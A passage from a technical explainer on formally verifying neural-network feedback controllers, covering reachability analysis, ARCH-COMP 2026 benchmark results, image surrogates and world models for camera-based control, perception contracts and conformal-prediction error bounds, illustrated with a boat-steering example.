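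Boxes are particularly poor for turning vehicles. If a square box turns through 45 degrees, the upright box needed to contain it is 1.41 times as wide. After eight such turns, the vehicle has completed a full circle and the box is 16 times as wide as it was at the start, even if the true set hasn't grown. Akinwande and colleagues suggest that this effect is probably why CORA, which uses polynomial zonotopes, was faster than CLIPPER on their benchmarks with turning vehicles.

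### Splitting the starting set

Ignoring the link between the cross-track error and the steering command loosens the bound less when the starting set is smaller. If we cut the cross-track range from −1 to 1 into four equal pieces, plain interval arithmetic bounds the next error by 0.8 instead of 1.55. With 100 pieces, the bound is 0.56, close to the exact 0.55. But the gain doesn't last, because each piece grows. With four pieces, the radius of each grows from 0.25 to 0.425 after one step.

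Splitting also takes much more computation as the number of state variables rises. A simple model of a boat has six: two for position, one for heading and three for its forward, sideways and turning speeds. Halving every range once gives 64 pieces, and doing it again gives 4,096. Tools reduce the number by splitting only the ranges that matter most, and can process the pieces in parallel.

CLIPPER can also split the set of states in the middle of a run, where the looseness may first become a problem. On two benchmarks, with 96 pieces each, this made the final set's volume 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting set did.

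### Working backwards from danger

A tool can also start from the unsafe states and compute which earlier states lead to them. Suppose there are rocks more than 2 metres to the right of the track, and the bound on the network is valid up to 5 metres. With wind and current, the next cross-track error is at most 0.5x + 0.25. This exceeds 2 only if x is above 3.5, so a boat that is clear of the rocks cannot hit them one step later.

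Proving that a vehicle reaches a goal requires a different calculation from proving that it avoids danger. Suppose the boat should be within 0.6 metres of the track after one step. With favourable wind and current, it can get there from up to 1.7 metres away, but it is certain to get there only if it starts within 0.7 metres. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the states that may reach a set from those that must reach it. To prove that the vehicle avoids danger, a tool must find every state that may reach the unsafe set, though including extra states does not invalidate the proof. Proving that the vehicle reaches its goal requires states that must reach it, and the tool can safely omit some of them.

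Backward analysis of a network is difficult because many inputs can give the same output. A ReLU, for instance, outputs 0 for every input that is not positive. FABRIC combines backward with forward analysis, so neither has to cover the whole problem. It requires a fully connected ReLU controller, which is a common design, but this requirement rules out the smooth activation functions used in several closed-loop benchmarks.

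Backward analysis can also reveal failures. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) used it to show that networks trained to reproduce an early version of the aircraft collision-avoidance system are unsafe in the closed loop. A proof of Property 3 doesn't rule out such failures, because the property concerns a single advisory.

### ARCH-COMP 2026

The closed-loop counterpart of VNN-COMP is a category of the annual ARCH-COMP competition. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents the results of four tools on twelve benchmarks. The organisers ran all four on the same server and chose not to rank them. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, uses polynomial zonotopes. CROWN-Reach combines CROWN's bounds on the network with Taylor models of the plant. JuliaReach combines Taylor models with zonotopes, and immrax uses interval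 methods and polytopes.

The table shows the times in seconds for selected benchmarks. In the airplane benchmark, the requirement is false, so those times are for finding a counterexample.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Unicycle model of a car | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Quadrotor | 33.4 | 3,465.8 | No proof |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 411.6 | 134.9 | No proof |
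| Navigation, robust training | 2.3 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | No proof | 67.3 | 824.7 |
| Spacecraft docking | No proof | No proof | No proof |
| Cart-pole | 227.2 (smaller starting set) | No proof | No proof |
| Airplane (counterexample) | 6.8 | 6.1 | 1.9 |

In the 23 reported cases from the twelve benchmarks, CORA proved 14 (including cart-pole from the smaller starting set), disproved 7 and left 2 undecided. The returning tools' results had barely changed since 2025, though JuliaReach was much faster on several benchmarks.

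For the quadrotor problem, the way a tool stores the set of possible states matters more than computing power. The quadrotor has twelve state variables and must climb to about 1 metre within 5 seconds. CORA took 33 seconds to prove this. CROWN-Reach needed nearly an hour and split the starting set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach succeeded only when its developers reduced each starting range to a hundredth of its width, from ±0.4 to ±0.004.

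In the navigation benchmark, a robot must steer around an obstacle and reach a goal. One controller learned by ordinary reinforcement learning from individual states, and the other learned from whole sets of states, which favours networks that behave similarly throughout each set. CORA took 412 seconds, with repeated splitting, to prove the first controller safe and 2.3 seconds for the second. CROWN-Reach used 640 pieces for the first and 25 for the second, while JuliaReach could prove only the second. Training can therefore make a closed-loop proof much easier, as it does for image classifiers. Sasaki and colleagues don't compare how well the two controllers drive, so it is unclear whether the second drives worse.

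No tool solved the docking benchmark, even though the spacecraft has only four state variables and linear equations of motion. CORA's simulated runs looked stable, but its reachable set grew enormously over the 40 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear requirement, which limits the spacecraft's speed according to its distance from the target. The starting margin is also tiny, since at the nearest corner of the starting set the spacecraft may be moving at 0.396 metres per second when the limit is 0.403. Even a slight overapproximation can therefore put the computed speed over the limit. JuliaReach found a proof for an easier version with half the range of starting speeds.

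In the cart-pole benchmark, a cart must balance a pole upright and hold it almost perfectly still between the eighth and tenth seconds. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a proof has to cover 500 cycles, while most of the other benchmarks last 50 or fewer. CORA could prove this only with each of the four starting ranges shrunk to 40% of its width, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the high control frequency makes the approximations accumulate. If so, the boat may also be hard to verify, since it goes through 300 cycles in a minute.

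immrax assumes that the network updates its command continuously instead of holding it between samples, and its results show how much this timing assumption matters. It proved the cruise-control requirement in 0.12 seconds and the requirement for the robust navigation controller in 33 seconds. But on the single-pendulum benchmark, it found a violation where the other three tools had proved the requirement. Both results can be right because they concern different systems. A boat's computer holds its commands between samples, so a proof for continuous updates wouldn't cover it.

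The controllers in the competition are all small, with at most a thousand units, five hidden layers and twelve inputs, and none takes images as input. The plants include cars, pendulums, aircraft and a spacecraft, but no boat or underwater vehicle. Verifiers for single networks can handle much larger ones, such as VGGNet16, but they only have to bound the output once, without feeding the result back into the next cycle. A rudder network with a few inputs would be well within the competition's size range, but the benchmarks don't show whether a tool could also handle waves and a hull's slow response for a whole minute.

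### When the equations of motion are wrong

All these proofs assume that f describes the real vehicle. The cross-track model assumes that the boat moves sideways as soon as the network commands it, but the boat in the earlier buoy example takes 2 seconds to respond. If the same network steers that boat, each command takes effect four steps late. With no wind and a network that follows u = −x exactly, a boat that starts 1 metre to the right of the track swings to 1.75 metres on the left, then to about 2.9 metres on the right, and the swings keep growing. The proof that the boat never leaves the 1-metre corridor is still correct for the model, but it doesn't cover a boat with this delay.

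*Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) sorts the differences between a simulated and a real vehicle into three groups: dynamics and surroundings, sensing, and computer timing. In a closed loop, errors from these sources can combine. For example, a late command based on a slightly wrong position may push a vehicle further off course than either error would alone.

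One remedy is to add a bounded disturbance to the model, as we did for wind and current. The same term can cover any error in the equations that moves the boat by no more than the stated amount per step. In the example, a disturbance of up to w metres gives a final radius of 0.1 + 2w metres, so every extra 10 centimetres of disturbance widens the corridor by 20 centimetres on each side. Large bounds can make the guarantee useless in a narrow channel, which was the Navy's complaint about conservative methods. A disturbance is also a poor way to model delay, because the delayed boat is 0.5 metres from its modelled position on the first step and the gap grows with the swings. The engineer should add the delay to the equations and use the disturbance for whatever error remains.

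Measurements can determine how large the disturbance should be. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) calls a model conformant if its reachable set contains everything the real system can do, at every time step and in every test case. A safety proof for such a model also holds for the real system. *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (2024) describes how to choose the uncertainty automatically so that the model encloses a robot's recorded measurements. For the boat, an engineer would record its track, compare each position with the model's prediction and make the disturbance large enough to cover every difference.

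*Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) shows that combining conformant models of separate parts gives a conformant model of the whole. Engineers could therefore test the engine, rudder and hull separately and combine the results. The approach is partly meant to reduce development costs, because a mismatch between model and vehicle may otherwise hide unsafe behaviour until late testing, when correcting it means revisiting the whole design.

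But *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* acknowledges that engineers can check conformance only for a finite number of recordings and can't prove it in general. If 1,000 independent steps all stay within the bound, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of steps exceed it. At two steps a second, that still allows about 20 violations an hour. Steps on a real voyage also aren't independent, and recordings from a calm week contain little information about a gale.

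The plant can also include people, whose behaviour is harder to bound than a hull's. One ARCH-COMP benchmark is a system that advises a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The requirement is meant to hold for every acceleration the pilot might choose, but the tools checked simplified versions in which the pilot always chooses by the same rule. For one starting climb rate, CORA and CROWN-Reach both proved the requirement when the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, but found a violation when the pilot always chooses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together. A proof about the boat would need similar assumptions about the helmsman of the other vessel.

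Few researchers have compared such proofs with how a real vehicle behaves. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, trained a dozen networks to steer a small racing car using LiDAR, which measures distances with laser beams, and ran experiments on the real car. Where conditions were similar to the model, verification was strongly correlated with safe driving. They also found patterns of LiDAR faults and proposed using them to train more robust controllers. The verification tools of the time could handle only about 40 laser beams, while a typical scan has 1,081.

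## Including the camera in the proof

A LiDAR scan is fairly easy to include in a proof, because simple geometry gives the distance from the car to the nearest wall along each beam. The image that the boat's camera records 60 metres from the buoy, however, depends on the sun, the haze, the waves and the dirt on the buoy as well as the boat's position and heading. A proof would need the set of all images that the camera might record from each position, and nobody has defined that set mathematically.

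Some closed-loop proofs, such as those by Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, therefore replace the camera with an image surrogate, a model g that computes an image from the state x and a few extra numbers z:

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, N(g(xₜ, zₜ)))

Here N covers everything between the image and the command (the perception network and the controller), and f is the plant. The numbers in z are latent variables, which represent whatever changes the image without being part of the state, such as the light. The engineer gives each one a range, and the proof has to hold for every value in that range. If g consists of operations that a verifier can bound, then g and N together form one network with only a few inputs, like the rudder controller, and reachability tools can analyse it in the same way.

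### Drawing the image by geometry

For very simple scenes, an engineer can write g by hand. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) did this in *NNLander-VeriF* for an aircraft approaching a runway. They reduced the runway to two edge lines in a black-and-white image of 16 by 16 pixels and used the pinhole camera model, in which an object's size in the image is inversely proportional to its distance. For example, a 2-metre buoy might be h = 1,600/D pixels tall at a distance of D metres, which gives 20 pixels at 80 metres and 40 at 40 metres. A ReLU network can't compute this division exactly, because its graph consists of flat pieces.

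Santa Cruz and Shoukry got around the division by describing the state in pixels, which in the buoy example means using h in place of D. ReLUs can then compute the image from the state, and the division moves into the equations of motion, which a separate part of the method handles. For example, when the boat moves 1.6 metres closer, h becomes 1,600/(1,600/h − 1.6).

A pixel takes the value 1 if a runway line crosses one of its four edges. To check this, the method compares the signs of pairs of linear expressions, a and b. They have the same sign exactly when |a + b| − |a| − |b| = 0, and since |v| = ReLU(v) + ReLU(−v), ReLU units can compute this expression. The method needs 68 units per pixel for each line, or about 35,000 for the whole image with two lines.

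Santa Cruz and Shoukry joined this hand-built network to a controller with two layers of 128 units. For each small region of states, they calculated how much the commands could vary with the aircraft still guaranteed to avoid unsafe states for 20 steps. A verifier then checked that the commands varied less than that. They report that the controller passed, in an average of 76 seconds per region. At that rate, all 4,096 regions would take about 86 hours. The model includes no image noise, and the computation grows with the number of pixels. At sea, an engineer could draw the horizon and a buoy this way, but not the surface of the water.

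### Learning to draw from examples

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, trained a network to generate the camera images. In their example, an aircraft with a camera on its wing taxis along a runway at 5 metres per second. Its state is its distance p from the centreline and its heading error θ. A small network estimates both from an image, and the steering angle is −0.74 times the estimate of p minus 0.44 times the estimate of θ.

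Their surrogate is a conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN). A generator network turns a state and two latent variables into an image. A second network learns to tell generated images from real ones, and the generator is trained to produce images that the second network classifies as real. The "real" images were 10,000 flight simulator pictures of the same 200 metres of one runway, reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels. The latent variables should capture what the state leaves out, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view.

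Katz and colleagues divided the states into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier bounded the steering angle over all states in the cell and all values of the latent variables. They used these bounds to determine which cells the aircraft could enter next. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from a large set of starting states, and that an aircraft starting on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees settles near the centreline within 16 seconds. The check was inconclusive for an aircraft near the edge and pointing outwards, which probably has no room to turn.

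To get these proofs, Katz and colleagues had to simplify the surrogate. They trained a smaller, fully connected network to imitate the original convolutional generator, which most verifiers of the time couldn't handle. They also cut the range of the latent variables from ±1 to ±0.8, because the generator produced flawed images near the ends of the original range.

The proofs were also loose, and Cai and colleagues found two causes. First, bounding the steering angle separately from the position loses the link between them, as in the cross-track example. They restored the link by including the equations of motion in the calculation. Second, the method rounded the reachable set outwards to whole cells after every step. They reduced this error by joining several copies of the loop into one large network, so that the set was rounded less often. With two steps joined, the taxiing aircraft's final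 reachable set covered 240 cells, compared with 661 for the original method.

Rounding alone can make a proof fail. Cai and colleagues also studied a car that must brake for a stationary vehicle. Each cell covers 0.6 metres of distance and 0.3 metres per second of speed, and the loop runs 20 times a second. A car 60 metres away moving at 0.3 metres per second travels 1.5 centimetres in one step. But after rounding, the computed set includes the next cell, which is 0.6 metres closer, and the top speed in the set is again 0.3 metres per second. After about 100 steps the set reaches the obstacle, although the car would have stopped almost at once.

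Cai and colleagues couldn't prove any cell safe when they rounded after every step. Joining two steps let them prove 384 of the 10,000 cells safe, and joining three raised that to 2,669. Simulations from another 3,463 cells ended in crashes, and the remaining 3,868 were undecided. Joining more steps made the network too large to analyse in a practical time. Running the loop 5 times a second left only 3.5% of cells undecided, because the car moves further between roundings. But the slower controller was slightly worse, and the number of cells with simulated crashes rose by 4.4%.

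### Moving each object separately

A learned generator can misplace an object or blur its outline, and the proof would not reveal the error. In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) return to geometry, but use pictures instead of lines. They split a scene into parts, such as the cart and the pole in the cart-pole system, and store a picture and an outline of each. The state determines how far each part moves or turns. An existing method, DeepG, then bounds each pixel by linear functions of that movement. These functions preserve the link between the state and the image, which fixed limits on each pixel would lose.

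The method then pastes the parts back over the background. Where a part covers a share α of a pixel, the pixel's value is

α·part + (1 − α)·background

Suppose a buoy of brightness 0.2 covers a fraction α of a pixel, where α is between 0.2 and 0.6, and the water behind it has brightness 0.5. The pixel's brightness is 0.2α + 0.5(1 − α) = 0.5 − 0.3α, which lies between 0.32 and 0.44. Bounding the two terms separately would give the wider range 0.24 to 0.52, because α could then be 0.6 in one term and 0.2 in the other.

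Estornell and colleagues tested the method on a pendulum, the cart-pole system and a two-jointed arm, with colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels. At that size, bounding the images took 4 seconds for the pendulum and 26 seconds for the arm. The reachable sets were useful for several steps. For the arm, they loosened faster with the largest images than with smaller ones. This may be because larger images are harder to bound. Each image size also had its own controller, and the one for the largest images may have behaved more erratically.

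The bounds are sound if the scene consists of separate parts that move in the stated way. This assumption suits simple simulated systems. A buoy in front of a calm sea might nearly satisfy it, but a breaking wave does not, because it changes shape from one image to the next.

### World models with and without latent variables

Newer surrogates are world models, networks that learn to reproduce what a sensor records in an environment. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that latent variables harm verification. A cGAN's latent variables have no physical meaning, so the engineer has to give them wide ranges, and the generator then produces many images that the camera never would. The paper's world model has no latent variables and generates exactly one 96-by-96-pixel greyscale image for each state.

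Geng and colleagues trained the model to be accurate where errors would change the controller's command. They covered small patches of each image to find which pixels affect the command, and gave errors in those pixels more weight. They also penalised the model whenever the controller's command for a generated image differed from its command for the camera's image. On a benchmark in which a car must climb a hill, this penalty reduced the average command error from 0.248 to 0.018.

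With the same verifier, the computed range of the safety margin was 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a cGAN. Bounding the image model and the controller still caused about 70% of the remaining looseness, and the equations of motion caused the rest. Splitting the starting set helped most along the variable with the largest effect on later commands, even if that variable, like the cart's speed in the cart-pole system, is not visible in the current image. Choosing splits this way left 8% of the cart-pole's starting set undecided after 800 seconds, compared with 22% when every range was halved. For a braking car with four variables, 56% remained undecided, although each run lasted only 20 steps.

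Removing the latent variables also removes some of the difficulty that the proof should address. For the boat, the model would include only one image per position, with the sun and waves always the same.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, kept latent variables but gave them a physical meaning. In their colour model for the braking car, the only one is the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees. The state determines the layout of the image, and the sun's height adjusts its appearance by

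(1 + γ(z))·h + β(z)

where h is a grid of values inside the model, and γ and β are linear functions of z. The model applies this adjustment once near the end and once to the image itself, so the sun changes the brightness and colour of the scene but can't move the car ahead. A proof then applies to a range of conditions that an engineer can name. The proof lets the sun's height change at every step, which is sound but pessimistic. The model has about 29,000 parameters and takes 30 seconds to train.

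### Proving the braking car safe, cell by cell

Akinwande and colleagues demonstrated a complete procedure on the braking car. One network estimates the distance to the obstacle from a 32-by-32-pixel image, and a second network turns this estimate and the true speed into a braking command. The car must stop before it reaches the obstacle.

1. **Partition.** Divide the starting set, with distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second, into 10,000 cells.
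2. **Falsify.** Simulate 5,000 random starts in each cell, with random latent variables. If one run crashes, mark the whole cell unsafe.
3. **Analyse forward.** For each remaining cell, bound the images, then the commands, then the next states, for up to 238 steps. The cell is safe if the highest possible speed falls to zero while the lowest possible distance is still positive.
4. **Refine.** If the bounds are too loose, improve the slopes of the ReLU relaxations and split the cell into smaller ones, usually at most 36 but 144 for three of the cells.
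5. **Join steps.** Analyse several steps as one calculation, as Cai and colleagues did.
6. **Analyse backward.** Take a set from the forward analysis and work back from the obstacle to show that no state in the set can reach it in the remaining time.

The table compares the results. The grey images come from Cai and colleagues' cGAN, so both methods faced the same problem there.

| Surrogate | Method | Proved | Crash found | Undecided | GPU-hours |
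|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cGAN, grey | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| cGAN, grey | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| World model, colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The new procedure settled every cell of the grey version. It needed less than 10 GPU-hours for the 2,669 cells that Cai and colleagues had proved, and about 1,030 for the cells they had left undecided. Backward analysis settled 3,774 cells and forward analysis 2,208, while joining steps settled only three. For the colour version, Akinwande and colleagues had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 undecided cells. They estimate that finishing would bring the total to about 3,600 GPU-hours.

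Much of this result depends on how quickly the car slows down. At full braking it slows at 7.9 metres per second squared, so stopping from 30 metres per second takes about 57 metres. In nearly a third of the starting set, the car crashes even if it brakes fully from the first moment, which accounts for most of the crashes. Without any braking, the car still slows at 2.5 metres per second squared, enough to stop in time from another 38% of the set. The images therefore affect the outcome in only about 30% of the set.

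For the colour version, Akinwande and colleagues also replaced the original distance estimator, which uses attention (the mechanism behind transformers), with a convolutional one that is easier to bound. In 10 GPU-hours, they could prove 120 cells with the convolutional estimator and 10 with an attention-based one of the original size. But the convolutional estimator was less accurate, with an average error of 0.38 metres compared with 0.17 for the attention-based one. They do not claim that the proofs hold despite rounding errors in the software that computes the bounds.

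### Perception contracts

An engineer can also leave the images out of the proof and assume that, for each true state x, the perception network's estimate lies in a set M(x). Miao and colleagues call M a perception contract if it is narrow enough to prove the loop safe.

In the cross-track example, suppose the boat steers by a camera estimate x̂ of its distance to the right of the track. Wind and current push it by w, which is at most 0.2 metres per step in either direction:

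x(k+1) = x(k) − 0.5x̂ + w

To keep the boat within 1 metre of the track, x − 0.5x̂ has to stay between −0.8 and 0.8, which means

2x − 1.6 ≤ x̂ ≤ 2x + 1.6

When the boat is on the track, the estimate may be wrong by up to 1.6 metres either way. When the boat is 1 metre to the right, the estimate must lie between 0.4 and 3.6 metres. It can be too high by more than it can be too low, because an overestimate makes the boat steer back towards the track more strongly. These limits follow from the controller and the plant, without any images.

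*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) combines this kind of calculation with data. The method learns the centre of M from recorded estimates, using a separate linear function for each region of states. It then chooses the size and shape of the set around that centre so that the loop stays safe. CBMC, a program-analysis tool, checks the control code with M in place of the camera and the network. Finally, the method measures how well M matches the network's actual estimates.

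According to Miao and colleagues, earlier work built contracts from data for lane keeping and automated landing. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), which concerns landing, compares such contracts to the weakest assumption about one component that is enough to prove a requirement for the whole system.

Contracts suit large detectors because the computation needed for the safety proof doesn't depend on the number of pixels or the size of the network. But researchers can still only use recorded data to test whether every estimate lies in M. If spray on the lens makes the boat estimate a distance of 0.3 metres when the true distance is 1 metre, the contract no longer holds and the boat may leave the corridor.

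### The gap between the surrogate and the camera

Proofs with an image surrogate have a similar weakness. As Cai and colleagues acknowledge, a proof that the loop is safe with a cGAN doesn't guarantee safety in the real world. The camera may record an image that the surrogate can't produce, and the controller may respond to it with a dangerous command.

One answer is to use latent variables to make the surrogate's set of images large enough to include the real ones. To test this, Katz and colleagues used a verifier to find, for each training image, the closest image the generator could produce from the same state. The test showed that one generator had failed to learn large parts of the centreline dashes. But they did not expect exact matches, so even the training images may lie outside the set the proof covers. The training images also came from one stretch of runway, so the test does not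 cover other places or weather.

Another answer is to measure the surrogate's error. On new images from the driving simulator, Akinwande and colleagues' colour world model had a typical error of 0.118 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.191 for Cai and colleagues' colour generator. The world model had an advantage in this comparison, because it received the true height of the sun for each image, while the generator's latent variables stayed at the middle of their range. Even an error of 0.118 is large compared with the changes of 0.01 that altered the Boeing classifier's labels.

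The effect on the command is a better measure, since the image affects the vehicle only through the controller. For the braking car, Geng and colleagues found an average command error of 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, the car's path differed from its path with the simulator's images by 4.5% of the range of the state variables. But an average over test images doesn't give the largest possible command error. An engineer who knew that maximum could add it to the plant as a disturbance, and the proof would then cover the camera too. In the cross-track example with wind and current, a speed error of up to δ metres per second would widen the final corridor by δ metres on each side.

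Akinwande and colleagues cite evidence that failures found in world models also occur in real systems. This supports using a surrogate to search for failures, but a proof requires the converse, that every failure of the real system also occurs in the surrogate. None of these studies tested that with a physical camera. Katz, Cai, Geng, Akinwande and their colleagues trained or tested their surrogates on images from simulators, so there is a second gap between the simulator and real conditions at sea.

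Geng and colleagues suggest a statistical bound on the difference between the two paths as future work. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) treats both the safety of the modelled loop and the model's fit to the place where the vehicle will operate as probabilistic rather than certain.

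## Statistical bounds on perception errors

Engineers can check the error limits in a perception contract only against recordings, but they can use statistics to attach a probability to the result. They measure the estimation errors, compute an error bound that holds with a stated probability, and run the closed-loop analysis with this bound in place of the camera and the network.

### From 99 recorded errors to a bound

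The usual way to compute the bound is conformal prediction. It works for any network, although a poor network gets a wide bound. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe the simplest version, split conformal prediction:

1. Divide the data into two parts and train the network on one of them.
2. For each of the K examples in the other part, compute a score, such as the distance between the estimate and the true value.
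3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
4. For a failure rate of δ, take the score at position (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. This is the bound.

Suppose a network estimates the boat's distance from its planned track, and the engineer records one error from each of 99 separate runs. For a failure rate of 5%, the bound is the 95th smallest error, because (99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95. If that error is 0.5 metres, the error in the next run will be at most 0.5 metres with a probability of at least 95%.

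Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, give a short proof based on ranks. If all the runs are independent and take place under the same conditions, the next error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when it is added to the 99 recorded errors. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest, in which case it can't exceed the 95th smallest recorded error. The proof doesn't assume that the errors follow any particular distribution.

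The 95% is an average over all the sets of 99 runs the engineer might have recorded. Some sets give a bound that is too small, and for about one set in twenty, at least 9% of new runs exceed the bound. Recording more runs reduces this variation. Low failure rates also require many runs, because the position in step 4 must not exceed K. A failure rate of 5% needs at least 19 runs, and a rate of one in a million needs at least 999,999.

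The bound then enters the closed-loop analysis as a disturbance. In the earlier example, the boat steers by x(k+1) = x(k) − 0.5x̂ + w, where x̂ is the estimate of x and wind and current contribute at most 0.2 metres per step. If the estimate is wrong by at most b metres, a boat within r metres of the track will be within 0.5r + 0.5b + 0.2 metres after one step, and repeating the calculation brings this limit to b + 0.4. An error bound of 0.5 metres therefore keeps the boat within 0.9 metres of the track, but a bound of 0.7 metres allows it to drift up to 1.1 metres, outside the 1-metre corridor. This calculation is a proof, so its conclusion holds whenever the error bound does. However, the bound of 0.5 metres came from one error per run, and the proof needs a bound that holds at every step.

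### Covering every step of a run

The engineer can't treat successive errors in one run as separate examples, because they depend on each other. One solution is to compute a separate bound for each step and add up the risks. For 95% confidence over 50 steps, each bound may fail with a probability of 0.05 / 50 = 0.001. This requires at least 999 recorded runs, and with exactly 999, the bound for each step is the largest error recorded at that step. The boat in this example steers twice a second, so 50 steps last 25 seconds, and covering a full minute would require at least 2,399 runs.

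A better solution is to give each run a single score, its worst error. With 99 runs, the 95th smallest score bounds all the errors in the next run with a probability of at least 95%. The errors within a run can depend on each other in any way, because the method only compares whole runs. The disadvantage is that the bound is the same at every step, even if large errors are brief. If the estimates are usually within 0.3 metres but sun glare causes one error of 0.9 metres in most runs, the analysis has to allow for errors of 0.9 metres at every step.

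Engineers can also apply conformal prediction to the outcome of a run, as Lindemann and colleagues discuss for whole-system requirements. After 99 recorded passes of the buoy, the fifth smallest clearance is a lower limit for the next pass, again with 95% probability. This method needs no equations of motion, but it covers only wind and starting positions like those recorded. A closed-loop analysis covers every wind up to the stated limit, provided the wind doesn't make the estimates worse.

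### Bounds that depend on the vehicle's state

Perception errors often depend on where the vehicle is or how it is moving. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) uses this dependence to tighten the bounds. The method divides the possible states into regions and scores each run by its worst error in each region. Each region gets its own bound and share of the 5% failure rate. The risks still have to be added up, but over a few regions instead of many steps.

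For example, suppose the boat's estimates are wrong by up to 1 metre when it is within 0.5 metres of the track, and by up to 0.5 metres when it is further away. With a single bound of 1 metre, a boat at the edge of the corridor could be 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.2 metres from the track one step later. With two bounds, a boat in either region is at most 0.95 metres from the track one step later, which proves that it stays in the corridor.

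Geng, Waite and colleagues choose the regions with a genetic algorithm, which tries many divisions and repeatedly recombines the best. It favours tight bounds in the regions that the vehicle visits most and early in the run, because early looseness grows with every later step. They tested the method on two simulated systems and compared it with an earlier method whose bounds depend on time instead of position:

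- In Mountain Car, a weak engine forces a car to roll back up one hill before it can climb another. A network estimates the car's position from blurred images of 400 by 600 pixels, and each run lasts 90 steps.
- A racing car at one-tenth scale takes a corner using LiDAR, with 50 steps per run.

For each system, they simulated 4,000 runs and kept half for testing. The table shows the total size of the reachable sets over all steps (widths for Mountain Car, areas for the racing car) and the share of test runs in which every error stayed within its bound. For the time-based method, it shows the result with the smallest sets.

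| System | Bounds | Total size | Test runs within bounds | Hours of computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Time-based | 5.508 | 94.2% | 48 |
| Mountain Car | 2 regions | 9.845 | 95.1% | 116 |
| Mountain Car | 4 regions | 5.266 | 95.4% | 107 |
| Mountain Car | 7 regions | 4.360 | 95.2% | 256 |
| Racing car | Time-based | 2.469 m² | 94.6% | 196 |
| Racing car | 9 regions | 2.456 m² | 97.5% | 213 |

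For Mountain Car, seven regions made the reachable sets 21% smaller but took five times as long. With two regions, the sets were much larger than with the time-based method. For the racing car, the total area hardly changed, but the verified distance from the wall rose from 19.8 to 20.95 centimetres.

The tool spends much of its computing time analysing separate cases. When a reachable set overlaps two regions, the tool has to analyse it once with each bound. The racing car's controller adds more cases because it always steers fully left or fully right. Geng, Waite and colleagues therefore merge similar cases when there are more than 300. Lowering this limit to 50 cut the time for the racing car from 213 to 74 hours and reduced the verified distance only slightly, to 19.9 centimetres. At a limit of 25, the distance fell to 9 centimetres.

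### From error rates to a Markov model

A closed-loop analysis with an error bound assumes that the largest permitted error could occur at every step. This is very pessimistic for a network that is usually right and occasionally badly wrong. A probabilistic abstraction is instead a table of how often each error occurs. For each true state, it gives the share of images for which the network reports each possible estimate. Engineers fill it in by running the network on labelled images and counting the estimates.

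Combining the table with the controller and the equations of motion gives a Markov chain, which is a list of states with the probability of moving from each one to every other in one step. A probabilistic model checker, such as PRISM, then calculates the probability of reaching an unsafe state.

Suppose a channel has a centre lane and two side lanes, with rocks beyond them. At each step, a neural network reports which lane the boat is in. If it reports a side lane, the controller moves the boat one lane in the direction that would lead from that lane to the centre. If it reports the centre, the boat stays in its lane. When the boat is in the centre lane, the network is correct 90% of the time, and otherwise the boat moves to a side lane. When the boat is in a side lane, the network is correct 94% of the time, and the boat returns to the centre. The network reports the centre 5% of the time,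 and the boat stays where it is. It reports the opposite side lane 1% of the time, and the boat hits the rocks. A boat that starts in the centre has about a 25% chance of hitting the rocks within 300 steps.

This calculation treats each error as a new random draw from the table. It therefore greatly underestimates the probability of a long series of identical errors, which spray on the lens can cause, for example.

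### Changing conditions

Averaging error rates over different conditions can also mislead. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, studied TaxiNet, a Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the centreline of a taxiway and its heading. With headings sorted into three ranges, TaxiNet classified the heading correctly for 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. For dark images taken near the centreline with the aircraft pointing roughly along it, TaxiNet was correct 499 times but classified the aircraft as pointing well to one side 621 times.

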